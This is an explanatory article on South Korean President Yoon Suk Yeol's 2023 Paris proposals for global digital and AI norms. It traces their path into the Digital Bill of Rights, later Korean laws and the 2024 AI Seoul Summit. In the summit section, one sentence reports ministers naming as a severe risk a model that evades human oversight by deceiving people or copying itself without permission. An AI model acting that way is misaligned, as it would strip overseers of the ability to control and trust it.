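# Yoon Suk Yeol's 2023 Paris Initiative on Global Digital and AI Norms

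## The June 2023 speech in Paris and what it proposed

The Paris Initiative is the South Korean government's name for a set of principles on governing digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), and for a plan to create an international organisation that would turn such principles into rules. President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed both on 21 June 2023, in a speech to the Paris Digital Vision Forum at Sorbonne University. He wanted the United Nations to lead efforts to reach a consensus on how to set up the organisation. The English text of the speech has fewer than a thousand words and does not include the phrase "Paris Initiative", which Yoon's office and the Korean press used for his proposals.

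Yoon, a former prosecutor general, became president in May 2022. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025 over his declaration of martial law four months earlier.

### From New York to Paris

On 21 September 2022, nine months before Paris, Yoon gave a speech at New York University called the "New York Initiative". It was his first call for a new "digital order", his phrase for the rules, rights and duties that ought to govern digital technology. In *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, he warned that if might and self-interest governed digital technology, it would become a power that encroached on human freedom. He asked for equal access to data, a digital ecosystem that no class could monopolise, and action on the digital divide, the gap between people and countries with good access to the technology and those without. He spent only a sentence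 or two on AI, mentioning humans and machines living side by side and the need to rethink work. He proposed "voluntary norms" and no new organisation.

He then raised the theme at the B20, the business forum attached to the G20, in November 2022, at Davos in January 2023 and at Harvard University in April, according to *디지털 권리장전 해설서* (2023), the Ministry of Science and ICT's commentary on South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights. At Harvard he argued that a digital order would win acceptance and last only if it maximised people's freedom and welfare, gave them fair opportunities and took care of the weak. Lee, a ministry official, later wrote in *Digital Policy Vision and Strategy for Leading Digital Korea* that Yoon had highlighted the need for a new order in New York and presented "specific directions for global digital norms" in Paris.

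Between the two speeches, OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments began to argue in earnest about rules for AI. The day before the Sorbonne speech, Kim Tae-hyo, first deputy director of South Korea's National Security Office, told reporters that Yoon would go beyond the digital divide, which he had stressed in New York, and warn that AI might threaten human freedom even as it made life more convenient. Asia Business Daily reported the briefing in *Yoon Delivers Digital Norms Speech at Sorobonda University During Official Reception*.

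Digital rules were not why Yoon was in Paris, though. He had come for the general assembly of the Bureau International des Expositions, the body that awards World Expos, where Busan was competing with Riyadh and Rome to host the Expo of 2030. He presented Busan's case in English on 20 June. On the day of the Sorbonne speech he also attended an event at which six European companies promised investments worth $940 million, and he finished with a reception for Expo delegates, according to Korea Daily's *European high-tech entities to invest nearly $1B in Korea*. (Riyadh won the vote that November.)

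How far the speech served the Expo bid is debatable. AsiaNews' *Yoon proposes a body to develop digital rules* called the two closely linked because "Technology for Humanity" was one of Busan's subthemes and South Korea was promoting itself as a leader in digital innovation. That is the news agency's own inference; Yoon mentioned neither Busan nor the Expo at the Sorbonne. He had also pursued the digital order at several earlier venues and regularly visited universities on his foreign trips, so he is unlikely to have invented the theme for the Expo delegates. Sohn's (2023) *Partnerships for Tomorrow*, a government magazine article on the Paris visit, covered the Expo bid, the summit with President Emmanuel Macron and the investments but left out the Sorbonne, which suggests that the speech was not among the government's top priorities that month.

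The forum brought together scholars and public figures, including Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn; Raja Chatila, a Sorbonne professor active in European debates on AI ethics; and Daniel Andler, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne who writes on AI and humanism. Kim's *President Yoon declares the Paris Initiative at the Sorbonne University in Paris* also lists Maurice Lévy, former chairman of the advertising group Publicis; the novelist Bernard Werber; and Fleur Pellerin, a Korean-born former French minister. The Korean reports name no serving minister from another country and no UN official. Yoon was proposing an idea to an academic audience that had no mandate to negotiate it.

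### The principles

In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*, Yoon (2023) said that the French Revolution had given the world a new order and most countries their legal systems, and that the digital transformation now called for another new order. He said language models such as ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA had come close to human creativity, but the legal rights and duties over the source of that creativity remained undefined, and this confusion created a serious risk that society would fail to control the results. He added that about 40 AI-related laws had passed worldwide and that several countries, including South Korea, were drafting digital bills of rights.

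The principles follow without numbers in the English text, which the presidential office labels an unofficial translation. The ministry did count them, six months later, and arrived at seven. Its Korean headings, translated here, pair with the English text as follows:

1. Expansion of freedom and welfare. People must develop and use all digital technologies with respect for freedom and dignity, and so as to add to the well-being of humanity.
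2. Free trade in digital assets. Rights and duties over such assets need a clear definition, as regards both development and compensation, and people must be able to trade data and "output" under free contracts.
3. An end to the digital divide. Everyone must have the opportunity to develop and use digital technology. Training in digital literacy is fundamental to this, and the skills gap is a matter for the whole world to resolve.
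4. Fair access and compensation. Digital data and information are "public goods", so access to them must be fair and opportunities equal. Those who put investment and effort into developing them must get a fair valuation and impartial compensation.
5. Appropriate regulation of risk. To keep digital technology from endangering the well-being of the global community, those concerned must share and announce the relevant information promptly, and regulatory systems must ensure that appropriate action follows.
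6. Sanctions on illegal acts. Anyone who violates "such regulations" must face strict sanctions.
7. Close international cooperation. The entire global community must work together so that the rules apply in practice. Yoon called this the most important point, and it led him straight to his proposal for an organisation.

The fourth heading combines two statements that Yoon made separately, so a reader of the English text could just as easily count eight principles. The ministry's list does not include the organisation itself. Privacy is absent from both the list and the speech, although in New York Yoon had asked for a discussion of how to use personal information as public data while protecting it.

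The fourth point is hard to reconcile with the second, because on economists' strict definition the same data cannot be both a public good and a market asset. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using; street lighting is the usual example. Data meet the first condition, since copying a file does not use it up. They often fail the second, because whoever holds them can restrict access with a password or a contract. The trade in data depends on such restrictions, since sellers could not charge for data that everyone could get for free.

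Yoon probably meant, more loosely, that data matter so much to everybody that access ought to be fair. Read that way, the two ideas can be reconciled. Governments could open some data to all, such as weather records, and leave the rest to the market. Or the law could give everyone access to privately held data for a fee, much as radio stations in many countries may play any recording if they pay royalties. Yoon's "impartial compensation system" fits the second arrangement better, and so does the ministry's decision to put access and compensation under one heading. But an owner who has to grant access at a set fee no longer has freedom of contract. If an AI developer wanted a newspaper's archive to train a model, the publisher could not refuse or sell to one bidder only, as it could under free contract. This is close to the dispute over sources that Yoon had raised at the start of his speech,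 and the principles do not resolve it.

Yoon also appears to have broken with his position in New York. In 2022 he wanted "voluntary norms", but in 2023 he wanted strict sanctions. The Korean wording seems to have been even stronger than the English. In *Yoon Declares Paris Initiative*, an Asia Business Daily report translated from Korean, he asks for violations to count as "illegal acts", and the ministry's sixth heading uses the same expression. That expression presupposes a law, which an ethical code does not require.

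Still, the shift from voluntary to compulsory norms is narrower than it first appears. "Such regulations" refers to the rules on risk, so the sanctions belong to the fifth principle. Yoon threatened no penalty for companies that hoard data or governments that neglect digital literacy. The contrast also depends partly on a translator's choice of word in 2022. The presidential office used "voluntary norms", while Daum News' *Yoon underlines digital freedom at NYU forum* describes a system set up "autonomously and rationally". That wording is clumsy, but it hints at self-regulation more than at rules that people may ignore.

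Yoon clearly gave more weight to danger in Paris than he had in New York, where he mentioned "digital risks" only in passing. He spoke of existential crises that technology had brought on while its advantages blinded people, and he named climate change, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the disruption of democracy. ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the shift. Kim Tae-hyo's briefing gives some support for this, though Yoon did not explain the shift himself.

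AI takes up less of the speech than its later reputation as an AI initiative might suggest. Yoon uses the term four times, all in his opening description of the problem, and his principles refer only to digital technologies, digital assets and digital data. This breadth was deliberate. According to Korea Daily, the presidential office stressed that the initiative went beyond AI to cover data, computing capability and the digital basics, so that countries at any stage of digitalisation could apply it. The breadth also makes the principles less precise. The principle on risk reads most naturally as a rule for AI developers, who may learn of a dangerous flaw in a system before anyone else does, but Yoon did not distinguish powerful language models from online shops, or say who must report what, to whom, or how serious a danger must be before the duty applies.

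### The proposed organisation

In a single sentence, Yoon proposed "an international organization for establishing rules pertaining to digital ethics", which would also ensure that activities in the digital economy incorporated his principles. He then asked for continuing discussion of how to establish it, and said he thought it desirable for the UN to "take the leadership role" and draw out a consensus. Before closing, he called creating the organisation a pressing task that the world could no longer postpone.

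Accounts of the proposal differ on what the organisation would do. In the English text, it would write rules and ensure that people put the principles into practice, and the second task could mean anything from giving advice to policing. In Asia Business Daily's translation of the Korean speech, the organisation would only enact norms, which would apply the ethical principles to digital economic and social activities and serve as standards for them. This scope is wider than that of the English text, which mentions only the economy. The ministry's announcement of 22 June was more modest than either version. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon Suk-yeol Proposes Establishing an International Organization for Discussing Digital Norms* reports it as a proposal for an organisation "for discussions on digital norms", which might be no more than a standing conference. The rule-writing version has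 the best support because it appears in both the presidential text and press reports of Yoon's Korean speech.

Accounts of the UN's role also differ. In the English text, Yoon says the UN itself should lead the effort. Asia Business Daily reported that he preferred "a UN-affiliated agency", and *Yoon declares Paris Initiative, calls for digital norms, meets Paris youths*, a Maeil Business story on Daum News, referred to "a United Nations organization". The ministry's Korean excerpts from the speech omit this sentence. But both newspapers were translating from Korean and both described a body within the UN system, so Yoon probably referred to such a body and the official translator shortened it to "the UN".

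In all three versions, the UN or its agency would lead the search for consensus, but none places the new organisation inside the UN. AsiaNews wrote that Yoon wanted an organisation "under the United Nations", which goes further than the English version of the Paris speech. The reading is plausible, because Yoon used almost the same words at the General Assembly three months later, in the text that the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea published.

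Yoon left most of the decisions needed to set up the organisation for later. He did not say which states could join, or whether companies and researchers would have a seat beside them. He also named no legal basis, which matters because a treaty binds the states that ratify it but can take years to negotiate. The UN General Assembly can create a body much faster by resolution, but its resolutions are mostly only recommendations. Yoon did not mention funding, or say whether the organisation could inspect companies or hear complaints, or would only publish standards for states to adopt voluntarily.

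The biggest gap is that Yoon demanded sanctions without saying who would impose them. He mentioned them before the organisation, among his remarks on regulatory systems, which most naturally suggests that national authorities would punish violations while the organisation wrote the common rules. But he introduced the organisation when talking about making sure that rules apply worldwide, so a listener could reasonably have concluded that it would also enforce them. This matters because many governments could accept a body that publishes ethical standards, but far fewer would accept one with the power to penalise their companies.

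Yoon also did not say how the new organisation would relate to existing bodies. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's Paris-based agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, and he did not explain what a further organisation for digital ethics would add to it. A short keynote would not normally include a draft statute, and he did ask for further discussion, but at this stage he had given only the organisation's purpose and his preferred convenor.

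### Reception

The ministry, which was promoting the initiative, gave the most favourable account of the forum. According to Asia Business Daily, it announced that the main roundtable participants had expressed support for Yoon's speech, agreed with the direction of his norms, and offered suggestions from philosophy and the humanities. The report does not attribute any statement of support to a named participant. Gabriel, Chatila and the others plausibly favoured some international rules for digital technology, but it is harder to tell whether any of them wanted this particular organisation.

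Yoon's spokesman, Lee Do-woon, called the proposal "very timely". He told reporters that Yoon had raised the need for digital norms with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of Tesla, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recently spoken in similar terms. He also pointed to South Korea's own interests. If an organisation and norms came about, he expected a system in which the country would at least "not suffer disadvantages", Asia Business Daily reported. South Korea had an industry to protect, and so had reason to want a say in the rules before larger powers wrote them. Lee, the ministry official, counted it among only four countries with very large AI models of their own, alongside the United States, China and Israel.

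The speech seems to have drawn little attention outside South Korea, including in France. AsiaNews covered it mostly as part of the Expo campaign and called it unsurprising that a leading digital country would seek a role in making the rules.

Criticism of the proposal itself was also scarce at home. A post on the Korean blog 김종찬안보 (2023), *Yoon Seok-yeol 'French Revolution Freedom Revolution' Elimination of equality*, attacked the speech on the day Yoon gave it. The blogger complained that Yoon had credited the Revolution with "freedom and solidarity", dropping equality from its motto, and that he meant to spread his idea of freedom through sanctions. The official English text includes "liberty, equality, and fraternity", but this does not quite refute the charge, because the text is a translation and "freedom and solidarity" was a favourite pairing of Yoon's. He had used it the day before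 at an event with young entrepreneurs in Paris. The charge is weaker as a judgement on the principles, because two of them are about equal opportunity and access for all. The blogger did not discuss the proposed organisation.

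## South Korea's Digital Bill of Rights

On 25 September 2023, three months after the Sorbonne speech, the Ministry of Science and ICT published the Digital Bill of Rights, a non-binding charter of rights and principles for digital technology. The ministry counts the speech among the steps that led to the charter. But the government had been planning a charter since 2022, so the speech can at most have influenced its wording.

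### Drafting

After the New York Initiative of September 2022, the government issued a Korea Digital Strategy that called for a digital bill of rights, according to Lim in *Protecting Citizens' Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age*. Officials and experts met in Seoul that November to discuss the proposed bill. By then, researchers at Seoul National University had given the ministry a list of ten core values, including dignity, equality, labour and safety. Hong Seon-gi, a specialist in public law, said that a charter would not be binding but could guide legislation.

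Yoon announced the charter to an international audience at Davos in January 2023, promising that it would make the enjoyment of digital technology a universal right. On 3 May, seven weeks before the Sorbonne speech, the ministry set September as the publication date, according to *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized* in Asia Economy (Asia Business Daily in English). The ministry described its plan as a follow-up to Yoon's speeches in New York, in Davos and at Harvard.

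Three public research bodies prepared the outline: the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), the Korea Legislation Research Institute and the National Information Society Agency (NIA). They worked from foreign charters and a digital trends study that had begun in 2021, according to *디지털 권리장전 해설서*, the ministry's commentary.

That study was the source of the charter's central idea, a "digital shared prosperity society". The researchers described four possible futures, which differed in whether society pursues innovation or puts safety first, and in whether many people share the benefits or a few keep them. In a public survey, 62.3% of respondents preferred innovation with shared benefits, and 27.4% preferred shared benefits with safety first. The result helps explain why the charter has a whole chapter on innovation, which has no heading of its own in the Paris principles.

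The ministry held 14 consultation meetings with university presidents, young people, companies and others. A standing group included organisations for older people, disabled people and consumers. At its last meeting, in September, members said the draft reflected a wide range of opinion, but they wanted follow-up work to connect it to policy. In its commentary, the ministry lists the Paris speech among Yoon's addresses but does not include the forum in its account of the consultations. Yoon gave the forum a larger role, saying at New York University on 21 September that the charter would encapsulate his discussions at Davos, Harvard, the Sorbonne and elsewhere.

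### The charter beside the two speeches

The charter has a preamble, six chapters and 28 articles. The first chapter sets out five principles: freedom and rights, fair access and equal opportunity, safety and trust, innovation, and human well-being. Each of the other chapters elaborates one principle. The chapter on freedom includes a right to demand non-digital alternatives in public services and a right to rest away from digital connections.

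In his New York University speech (*Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon 2023), Yoon presented the five principles four days before the charter was published and told his audience that his points came from it. He had already made many of these points in his Paris speech. The table compares the two speeches with the ministry's official English text of the charter.

| Subject | Paris, 21 June | New York, 21 September | Charter, 25 September |
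|---|---|---|---|
| Digital assets | Clear rights and duties; free contracts | Almost the same | Article 13: proper protection; fair and free contracts |
| Data | "Public goods"; fair access | Almost the same | Article 15: more open data; fair access to public data |
| Risk | Prompt disclosure; a regulatory system | Almost the same | Article 18: prevention and management; clear disclosure |
| Sanctions | Strict sanctions for violations | None | None |
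| Rules that hinder innovation | Not among the principles | Active removal | Article 23: improvement of unreasonable rules |
| Countries with low digital access | A worldwide effort on the skills gap | Support for the "Digital South" | Article 27: more development cooperation |
| International organisation | Proposed, with the UN leading the search for consensus | Proposed again, without mention of the UN's role | Article 28: cooperation only |

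In New York, Yoon repeated the Paris sentences on assets, data and risk with little change, including the description of data as public goods. He extended the sentence on freedom and dignity to include "all AI systems". This repetition is weak evidence that the Paris principles influenced the charter, because the same officials may have worked on all three texts. More probably, the principles were an early version of material already intended for the charter.

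The charter departs further from the Paris principles than the New York speech did. For example, it omits the term "public goods." Article 15 promotes open data in general but guarantees fair access only to public data, meaning data held by government and other public bodies. The ministry merely encourages companies to open data of public interest voluntarily or sell it at a reasonable price. Private owners could therefore still refuse to sell, which removes most of the conflict in the Paris principles between access for all and freedom of contract.

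Article 13 protects digital assets that come from "personal investment and effort", but it omits Yoon's demand for a clear definition of rights and duties. The ministry acknowledges in its commentary that data is difficult to treat as property under existing law. South Korea has relied instead on narrower laws, such as a 2022 amendment to its unfair competition act that prohibits improper use of data.

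The article also does not settle who owns AI-created works, although Yoon had raised AI and creative rights in Paris. Park Yun-kyu, the vice minister who presented the charter, called such works "a different issue" and said the culture ministry was examining AI copyright, according to Asia Economy's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*.

In New York, Yoon left out his demand for strict sanctions, and the charter contains no penalties. Article 18 does keep the principle that the sanctions were meant to back up: there must be means and procedures for dealing with digital risks, and information about the risks must be transparent and easy to understand. Sanctions appear only in the ministry's commentary on the article, which says that measures against risk "may" include them, along with duties for the people and companies that create or manage the risk. The commentary's examples are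 hacking, fires in data centres and faulty software in self-driving cars, which are more ordinary than the existential crises of the Paris speech. As an example of what South Korea was already doing, the ministry cites 2023 rules that extended disaster-management duties to seven online service companies and eight data-centre operators.

Yoon's emphasis had shifted since June from punishing violations towards clearing obstacles for companies. In New York, he called for the active removal of "ineffective regulations that stifle innovation". Article 23 is milder. It provides for a regulatory framework that respects private autonomy and for improving unreasonable rules, taking into account the pace of technology, the maturity of the industry and public acceptance. The ministry adds that improvement can mean stricter rules where a new technology is dangerous.

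In New York he also added the term "Digital South" for countries where few people have access to digital technology or use it. He had already promised in 2022 to share South Korea's achievements with developing nations, and this time he could cite a $30 million project for Southeast Asian countries that he had announced earlier that month. Under Article 27, nations are to expand digital development cooperation. South Korea's digital aid rose from 270 billion won in 2018 to 450 billion won in 2022, according to the ministry.

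Article 28, on global digital norms, contains only a duty to cooperate, though it is the natural place for the organisation that Yoon had proposed in Paris. Nations "shall endeavor to cooperate" to institute and enforce universal norms, and to build "global cooperative governance mechanisms". The commentary gives the organisation as an example of such a mechanism, together with multilateral summits. The government had not dropped the idea. Yoon repeated it in New York, and Park said on publication day that his ministry would work towards it with the foreign ministry. The drafters may have wanted a text that other countries could accept without also accepting a new institution, though the ministry gave no such reason. They kept the word "enforce", which is the closest the charter comes to Yoon's insistence in Paris that the rules apply in practice.

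Much of the rest has no counterpart in either speech. Two articles cover privacy, one on people's control of their personal information and one on unlawful tracking. Others cover monopolies, the protection of children and damage to the environment.

### Legal force and reception

The charter is not law, so nobody can go to court over a breach of it. Park hoped that lawmakers and companies would use it as groundwork, much as the constitution guides judicial processes (Lee, "Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard," *Korea JoongAng Daily*, October 2023).

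The comparison overstates the charter's legal force. South Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down a statute for violating the constitution, but no court can do so for a violation of the charter alone. The charter's practical force came from Yoon, who told his ministries at the cabinet meeting of 25 September to base their AI and digital policies on it. A later president could withdraw that instruction. Some of the rights in the charter bind the state because they are already constitutional rights; the ministry's examples include free expression, privacy and freedom from discrimination. Newer ones, such as the right to non-digital alternatives, depend on legislation.

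The New York Sun's *Digital Bill of Rights Eyed by South Korea* called the bill's language "so high-flown" that it suggested an idealistic vision more than standards that all countries, agencies and companies would agree on. This criticism fits many of the bill's articles, which require "appropriate" or "necessary" measures and leave others to decide what those are.

The government answered that detail would follow. On 30 October the minister met officials from 24 ministries to discuss how to carry out the charter, according to Asia Economy's *Discussion on Establishing a 'New Digital Order' Gains Momentum*. The ministry then led a review in which 26 ministries and agencies reported on 52 issues, each linked to the relevant articles. It planned to repeat the review every year. In a survey for the review, 53.5% of respondents chose legal and institutional reform as a requirement for putting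 the charter into practice, more than any other measure. But the commentary with the results opens with a notice that it does not commit ministries to particular policies.

Observers disagreed about how much regulation to expect. *South Korea*, an analysis by Park, Chae and Mok of the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, emphasises the government's preference for self-regulation in the AI industry. Article 23 and the ministry's use of voluntary checklists for AI ethics support this reading. The Washington Times (2023) suggested instead that supporters of free markets might fear "the heavy hand of government". Park told the newspaper that the principles would guide later legislation, including a basic AI law that he expected within the year and perhaps compulsory watermarks on AI-generated products. The two accounts are compatible if the ministry wanted a law that still left much to self-regulation.

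Korean authors' and publishers' groups, including associations representing webtoons (online comics) and online newspapers, opposed a bill that would let developers train AI on copyrighted works without the authors' consent. The Korean Association of Newspapers called the unauthorised use of news for training copyright infringement. The ministry replied in its commentary that a government working group was discussing reform. The groups objected to the bill rather than the charter, but the dispute shows how little the charter settled. Authors could appeal to the protection of digital assets in Article 13, and developers to the promotion of open data in Article 15.

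Park also overstated the charter's novelty. He called it the first to cover the entire digital field, including AI, but his own ministry's survey of foreign charters includes a Portuguese one from 2021, with 13 principles on subjects from internet access and privacy to high-risk AI.

### The laws that followed

When the government published the charter, it promised an AI law and a Digital Inclusion Act. The National Assembly passed both in December 2024, a year later than Park had predicted for the AI law, and they took effect in January 2026. The Assembly, where the opposition held a majority, had impeached Yoon less than two weeks before the vote, so support for the two laws did not depend on support for him or his digital order.

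The charter's influence is easier to trace in the Digital Inclusion Act. Jong-sung Hwang headed NIA, one of the bodies that drafted the charter. His lecture slides present the policy in three steps, with the charter first, then a government-wide plan with 20 policy actions, and then the act. As an insider, he had reason to make the sequence look orderly, but the contents also match.

*Republic of Korea*, an account by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes rules on access to websites, mobile applications and self-service kiosks, as well as centres where older and disabled people can learn digital skills. Articles 6 and 14 of the charter concern access and digital literacy, and Article 26 of the act, on international cooperation, resembles the charter's final chapter. Park had used kiosks as an example in 2023, when he told The Washington Times that they discriminated against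 disabled shoppers. A 2021 amendment to South Korea's disability discrimination law had already required accessible kiosks, so the charter made an existing concern part of a wider programme.

The link to the AI Basic Act is weaker. A subcommittee of the Assembly had approved a combined AI bill in February 2023, seven months before the charter and four before the Paris speech. Microsoft (2024) called the charter the guiding framework for South Korea's vision on AI, but the paper also promoted cloud infrastructure, which Microsoft sells. The act's requirement to label AI-generated output fits what Park had said about watermarks. Its penalties are much milder than the strict sanctions of the Paris speech, with administrative fines capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

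President Lee Jae Myung's government, in office since June 2025, seems to rely on documents other than the charter. On 28 May 2026 the ministry and KISDI, another of the charter's drafters, announced a draft of national AI ethics principles. According to Digital Today, the draft builds on the government's 2020 AI Ethics Standards and takes account of the AI Basic Act. It is supposed to give ministries a common frame of reference, because it has become unclear how their separate guidelines relate to one another. Yoon had wanted the charter to serve much the same purpose for digital policy as a whole. The ministry's choice of the 2020 standards suggests that the charter is no longer its main reference for AI, although those standards were also the more obvious starting point because they were written specifically for AI.

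## The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024

On 21 and 22 May 2024, eleven months after the Sorbonne speech, South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit. The summit gave Yoon an audience of governments that could adopt a text, which he had lacked in Paris. But Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had started the summit series in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and its methods were already taking shape when South Korea became a co-host.

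### How South Korea came to host

Britain named the next two hosts on 1 November 2023, the opening day at Bletchley Park. South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would hold the next in-person summit in a year's time, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The Korean meeting was at first a modest one, meant to check on progress before the second full summit, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon to attend global AI Safety Summit by videoconference* (2023).

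The British announcement gave no reason for choosing South Korea. A Korean spokesperson said only that the country was a world leader in technologies like AI and recognised the importance of multilateral cooperation. The following April, Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, cited the country's "rich history of technological innovation" as a reason in the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). Neither the spokesperson nor Donelan mentioned Yoon's speeches on digital norms.

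Yoon addressed the leaders at Bletchley Park by video on 2 November, a day after the announcement, so the address cannot have won him the summit. He presented the Digital Bill of Rights and offered "active support" for an international organisation under the UN, according to *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), an account by the Ministry of Science and ICT published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders* adds that he promised to host an "AI Global Forum" in support of the organisation. He also promised to work with an AI safety network that others had proposed at the summit, and evidently saw no conflict between it and the UN organisation.

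In separate meetings with other governments, the Korean delegation argued for minimal regulation to avoid holding back the industry. This contrasted with the strict sanctions proposed in the Paris speech. The delegation also asked for support for Busan's Expo bid.

Later that month Yoon told the British Parliament that Sunak had shown "strong leadership in shaping a new order for the digital age", in a speech that South Korea's presidential office published. Yoon himself had been speaking about a new digital order for more than a year.

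### Yoon's opening remarks

Yoon and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. China was invited only to the ministers' session, as it had been at Bletchley Park.

In a joint newspaper article on the eve of the summit, the two leaders wrote that "significant gaps still remain" in AI governance, The Japan Times (2024) reported. They promised to ask companies to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk, and to take the next steps on global standards.

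Yoon (2024), in *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, placed the meeting in a line with his own work. He recalled his calls for new digital norms at the Sorbonne, at New York University and before the UN General Assembly, and then his government's announcement of the Digital Bill of Rights. He went on to argue for three goals:

- Safety, to minimise harm and preserve democracy. He welcomed the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and said South Korea would launch its own.
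- Innovation, through free and open research and development.
- Inclusivity, so that people benefit from AI wherever they live and however much they earn.

The published English text does not call for a new international organisation or mention sanctions. Yoon said that countries needed to establish digital norms at the global level, but his examples were existing efforts: the first General Assembly resolution on AI, and the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries had drawn up guidance for AI developers in 2023. This does not prove that he had given up on a new organisation, since a co-chair has good reason not to surprise his guests with a proposal that is not on the agenda. Still, he had raised the idea at the previous summit, and he passed up the best opportunity he would have to propose it to these governments as their host.

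UN Secretary-General Guterres called for "universal guardrails" on AI and supported creating a UN office for it, according to Ramage's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### What governments and companies agreed

The G7 members (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration at the leaders' session. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" and calls for more cooperation on all three. The signatories' most practical commitments are to support one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes and to keep helping developers apply the G7's code of conduct. The declaration sets no deadlines and no procedure for checking compliance.

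The same parties agreed to an annex on the science of AI safety. South Korea's presidential office's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) describes a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and lists steps the parties "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and creating tests together. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented this as a commitment to launch the network, which is stronger than the statement's wording. The institutes did launch it that November.

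On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted a longer statement, which appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risks of such models would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They gave two examples of severe risk: a model that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

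China took part in the ministers' discussions but does not appear among the signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* has Chinese representatives signing the ministerial statement, which the official list contradicts.)

Sixteen companies made the most specific promises by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the French summit. In it, the company was to state the threshold at which a model's risks would be intolerable, how it would keep them below that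 threshold, and what it would do if they reached it. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They must report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, but may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. More organisations had joined by February 2025, when the UK government updated its list.

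### The AI Global Forum

South Korea's foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' session on 22 May, in the same place and with mostly the same participants. Yoon had promised the UN this forum in September 2023. The presidential office noted this when it announced the programme, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held from Next Month*.

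In *Opening Remarks*, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul (2024) said that Yoon had advocated "digital ethics and governance on AI on a global level" during his visit to Paris in June 2023, and that the forum would give this vision further impetus. No other Korean official tied an event at the summit so directly to the Paris speech.

But the forum's purpose had changed. At Bletchley Park, Yoon had described it as a means of supporting an organisation within the UN. Cho did not mention a new organisation in his opening remarks. He complained that there were already so many AI initiatives that companies might face a patchwork of regulations, and he asked the international community to coordinate them. This concern could support an argument for a central body or against adding another institution, but Cho made neither argument.

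The forum produced the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Its 14 signatories included six Korean companies, and eight of the 14 had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before. The signatories promised to work with safety institutes, to identify AI-generated content with watermarks or similar means, and to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone could benefit from the technology. Lee Jong-ho, the minister of science and ICT, called the pledge "a voluntary commitment", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

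The Digital Bill of Rights also came up at the summit, where Prime Minister Han Duck-soo cited it as the starting point for South Korea's efforts to share digital technology with Southeast Asian countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher at Stanford University, argued in his keynote that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

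### The Declaration beside the Paris proposals

Several of Yoon's Paris principles have a counterpart in the Seoul Declaration. The signatories want to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries", which is close to his third principle, and they name human well-being and fundamental freedoms among their aims, as his first does. They also favour a "risk-based approach", in which the strictness of the rules depends on the danger. The Declaration does not include his demand that those concerned promptly disclose risks. The nearest equivalents are the annex's text on sharing information about models and the companies' promise to report publicly.

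The Declaration omits Yoon's more contentious points. It has no sanctions, no rights and duties over digital assets, and nothing on data as public goods or compensation for those who produce data. The ministers came somewhat closer to addressing this last subject. They undertook to make AI-related resources easier for small firms and researchers to obtain "while respecting and safeguarding intellectual property rights". Like Yoon in Paris, they did not say what should happen when access and ownership conflict.

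The Declaration also creates no new organisation, and it gives the UN a smaller role than Yoon had wanted in Paris. It supports UN work already in progress without making the UN the leader of a search for common rules. The signatories intend to work with initiatives "at the UN and its bodies", but also with the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They welcome the General Assembly's resolution on AI and the negotiations among UN members on a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They also look forward to the final report of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Guterres had set up.

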